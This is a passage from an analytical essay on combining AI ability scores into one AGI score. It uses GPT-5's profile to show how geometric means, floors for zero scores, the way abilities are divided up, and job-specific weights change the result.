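GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of the points available for each ability, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so the zero makes it 0% whatever the other nine are. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, or floor, which can represent the smallest competence a test could detect. The table shows how the results for this profile depend on the floor.

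| Rule | Zero stays zero | Zero becomes 0.0001% | Zero becomes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 15% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0.001% | 9% |
| Fourati's measure | 22% | 23% | 36% |

With a floor of 1%, the product of the ten scores is about 7.3 × 10¹⁵, and its tenth root, the geometric mean, is about 39%. With a floor of 0.0001%, the product is ten thousand times smaller and the mean falls to about 15%. Raising the memory score from 0.0001% to 1% therefore more than doubles the result, though nobody could observe the difference. Raising GPT-5's visual processing from 40% to 100% would add only about 1.5 points to the 15%.

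Fourati's paper is unclear about the floor. Its main formula uses a 0 to 100 scale with a floor of 0.000001, which would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%. Its table gives 16%, which fits a floor of 0.0001%, or one millionth of full marks.

A floor of 1% is at least as easy to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, each worth a tenth of an ability, so a model with a slight capacity to store memories could easily get zero. They say GPT-5 lacks "appreciable" long-term storage, which is weaker than saying it has none. With a floor of 5%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 45%.

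Averaging over many values of *p* makes the result less sensitive to very small floors, but not to a floor of 1%. It also means, oddly, that a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score about 38% on Fourati's measure with the floor of 0.0001%, while a system that scored 40% on everything would get 40% and rank higher. The second system may deserve to be called more general, but most people would find the first far more useful.

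Fourati supports the stricter score with the positive manifold, which Fourati takes as a sign that human abilities depend on one another. But correlations across people don't show that one person can't make up for a weakness, and psychologists themselves add up the scores. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's stricter score of 24% is closer than its ordinary average of 58% to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which are about 10% to 18% depending on the version. The stricter score and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things, so the closeness could easily be a coincidence. It would be convincing to show, across many models, that the stricter score predicts performance on new tasks better than the ordinary average does.

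The case against the arithmetic mean is stronger than the case for this replacement. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have no lasting memory, and they recommend reporting the profile as well as the total. Fourati also accepts that no single number captures general intelligence, and suggests reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter average. A large gap between the two is a sign that the profile is uneven.

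### When a geometric mean has no clear meaning

Multiplying scores makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the ability. Wechsler's scaled scores have no such zero, so their geometric mean depends on the units. GPT-4o's six verbal and perceptual scores were 15, 16, 19, 1, 2 and 6. Their geometric mean is 6.2, equivalent to an IQ of 81. Converted to IQ units first, the same scores are 125, 130, 145, 55, 60 and 80, and their geometric mean is 92. The arithmetic mean is about 99 in IQ units either way.

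*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) raises a related problem for every kind of average. Before adding two scores, one should ask whether a five-point gain means the same improvement in both. Putting them on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't ensure this. Wechsler's norms partly solve the problem, because three scaled points always equal one standard deviation among people of the same age. The AGI Score has no equivalent norms, so nothing shows that the step from 40% to 50% in auditory processing is as large as the same step in mathematics.

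### Who chooses the abilities and weights

Even with equal weights, the overall score depends on how the designer divides up the abilities. A designer could reasonably treat general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as one ability, since school teaches all three. GPT-5 would then average 97% on the combined ability, and its overall mean, now taken over eight abilities, would be 47% instead of 57%.

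Someone else might combine long-term memory storage and retrieval, which Jolakoski and colleagues list as a single broad ability in CHC theory. GPT-5 would then score 20% on the combined ability, and its arithmetic mean over nine abilities would be 61%. Its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54% without any change in its answers, because the zero would be averaged with the other score in the pair.

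The weights within each ability also matter. In the AGI Score, planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse quickly, and calculus is worth two. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and say they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth. They don't intend the score to measure economic value, and few employers would value these skills in that proportion.

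Lists based on human abilities leave out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention sensing distance with lasers and producing images directly, and they expect AI systems to develop more abilities that don't fit their list. DeepMind's list does include one form of perception with no direct human equivalent, language models' ability to take in text without seeing or hearing it. Leaving out extra abilities does no harm when deciding whether a machine matches people, but someone assessing what a system could do, or what danger it might pose, would miss them. They would also need to know what the system tends to do, such as how willingly it takes risks. Burnell and colleagues consider this essential but outside the scope of an ability profile.

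The choice of definition can also serve particular interests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither named a definition or test that would let others check the claim, and both companies profit from enthusiasm about AI.

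Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that anyone adopting a definition of AGI for public purposes should ask who wrote it, who benefits from it, who certifies the results and who may revise it. A company's interest in its own definition gives outsiders more reason to check it, but doesn't make the definition wrong. Aguilera Briones checked whether five kinds of definition supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance did. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so other assessors might disagree, but the exercise shows how much a verdict can depend on the definition.

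### One profile, two jobs

Weights are easier to justify when they come from a particular job. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* rates how much each task relies on each ability, converts the ratings to weights that add up to 1, and calculates a weighted geometric mean of the ability levels. The levels come from a logarithmic scale, so they are always above zero and need no floor. An ability that the task doesn't require gets a weight of zero and doesn't affect the mean.

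GPT-5's profile can illustrate the idea, with invented weights for two jobs. One is editing written reports. The other is guiding a visitor through an unfamiliar building by watching video from their phone and talking to them.

| Ability | GPT-5's score | Weight for editing | Weight for guiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 90% | 0.3 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70% | 0.2 | 0 |
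| Visual processing | 40% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Working memory | 40% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Speed | 30% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Auditory processing | 60% | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted arithmetic mean** | | **91%** | **40%** |
| **Weighted geometric mean** | | **90%** | **39%** |

The same system looks excellent for one job and poor for the other, and its total of 57% doesn't show how well it suits either. The rule for combining scores hardly matters here because the scores that count for each job are fairly similar to one another.

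The rule matters again if the editor has to remember a client's preferences for months. Suppose memory storage gets a weight of 0.1 and the other weights shrink in proportion. The arithmetic mean falls only to 82%, while the geometric mean falls to zero, or to 23% if the zero score is replaced by a floor of 0.0001%. Which result is more sensible depends on how the work is arranged. If the client can keep a page of preferences and attach it to every report, the model doesn't need to store anything, and memory storage should have a weight of zero. If the preferences emerge from hundreds of corrections that nobody writes down, the weakness may be decisive.

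Some requirements shouldn't go into an average. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives the example of legal research, where skill with numbers can't make up for a citation that nobody can trace. A law firm would do better to set a minimum standard for citations, reject any system that falls below it, and compare the rest on their other abilities.
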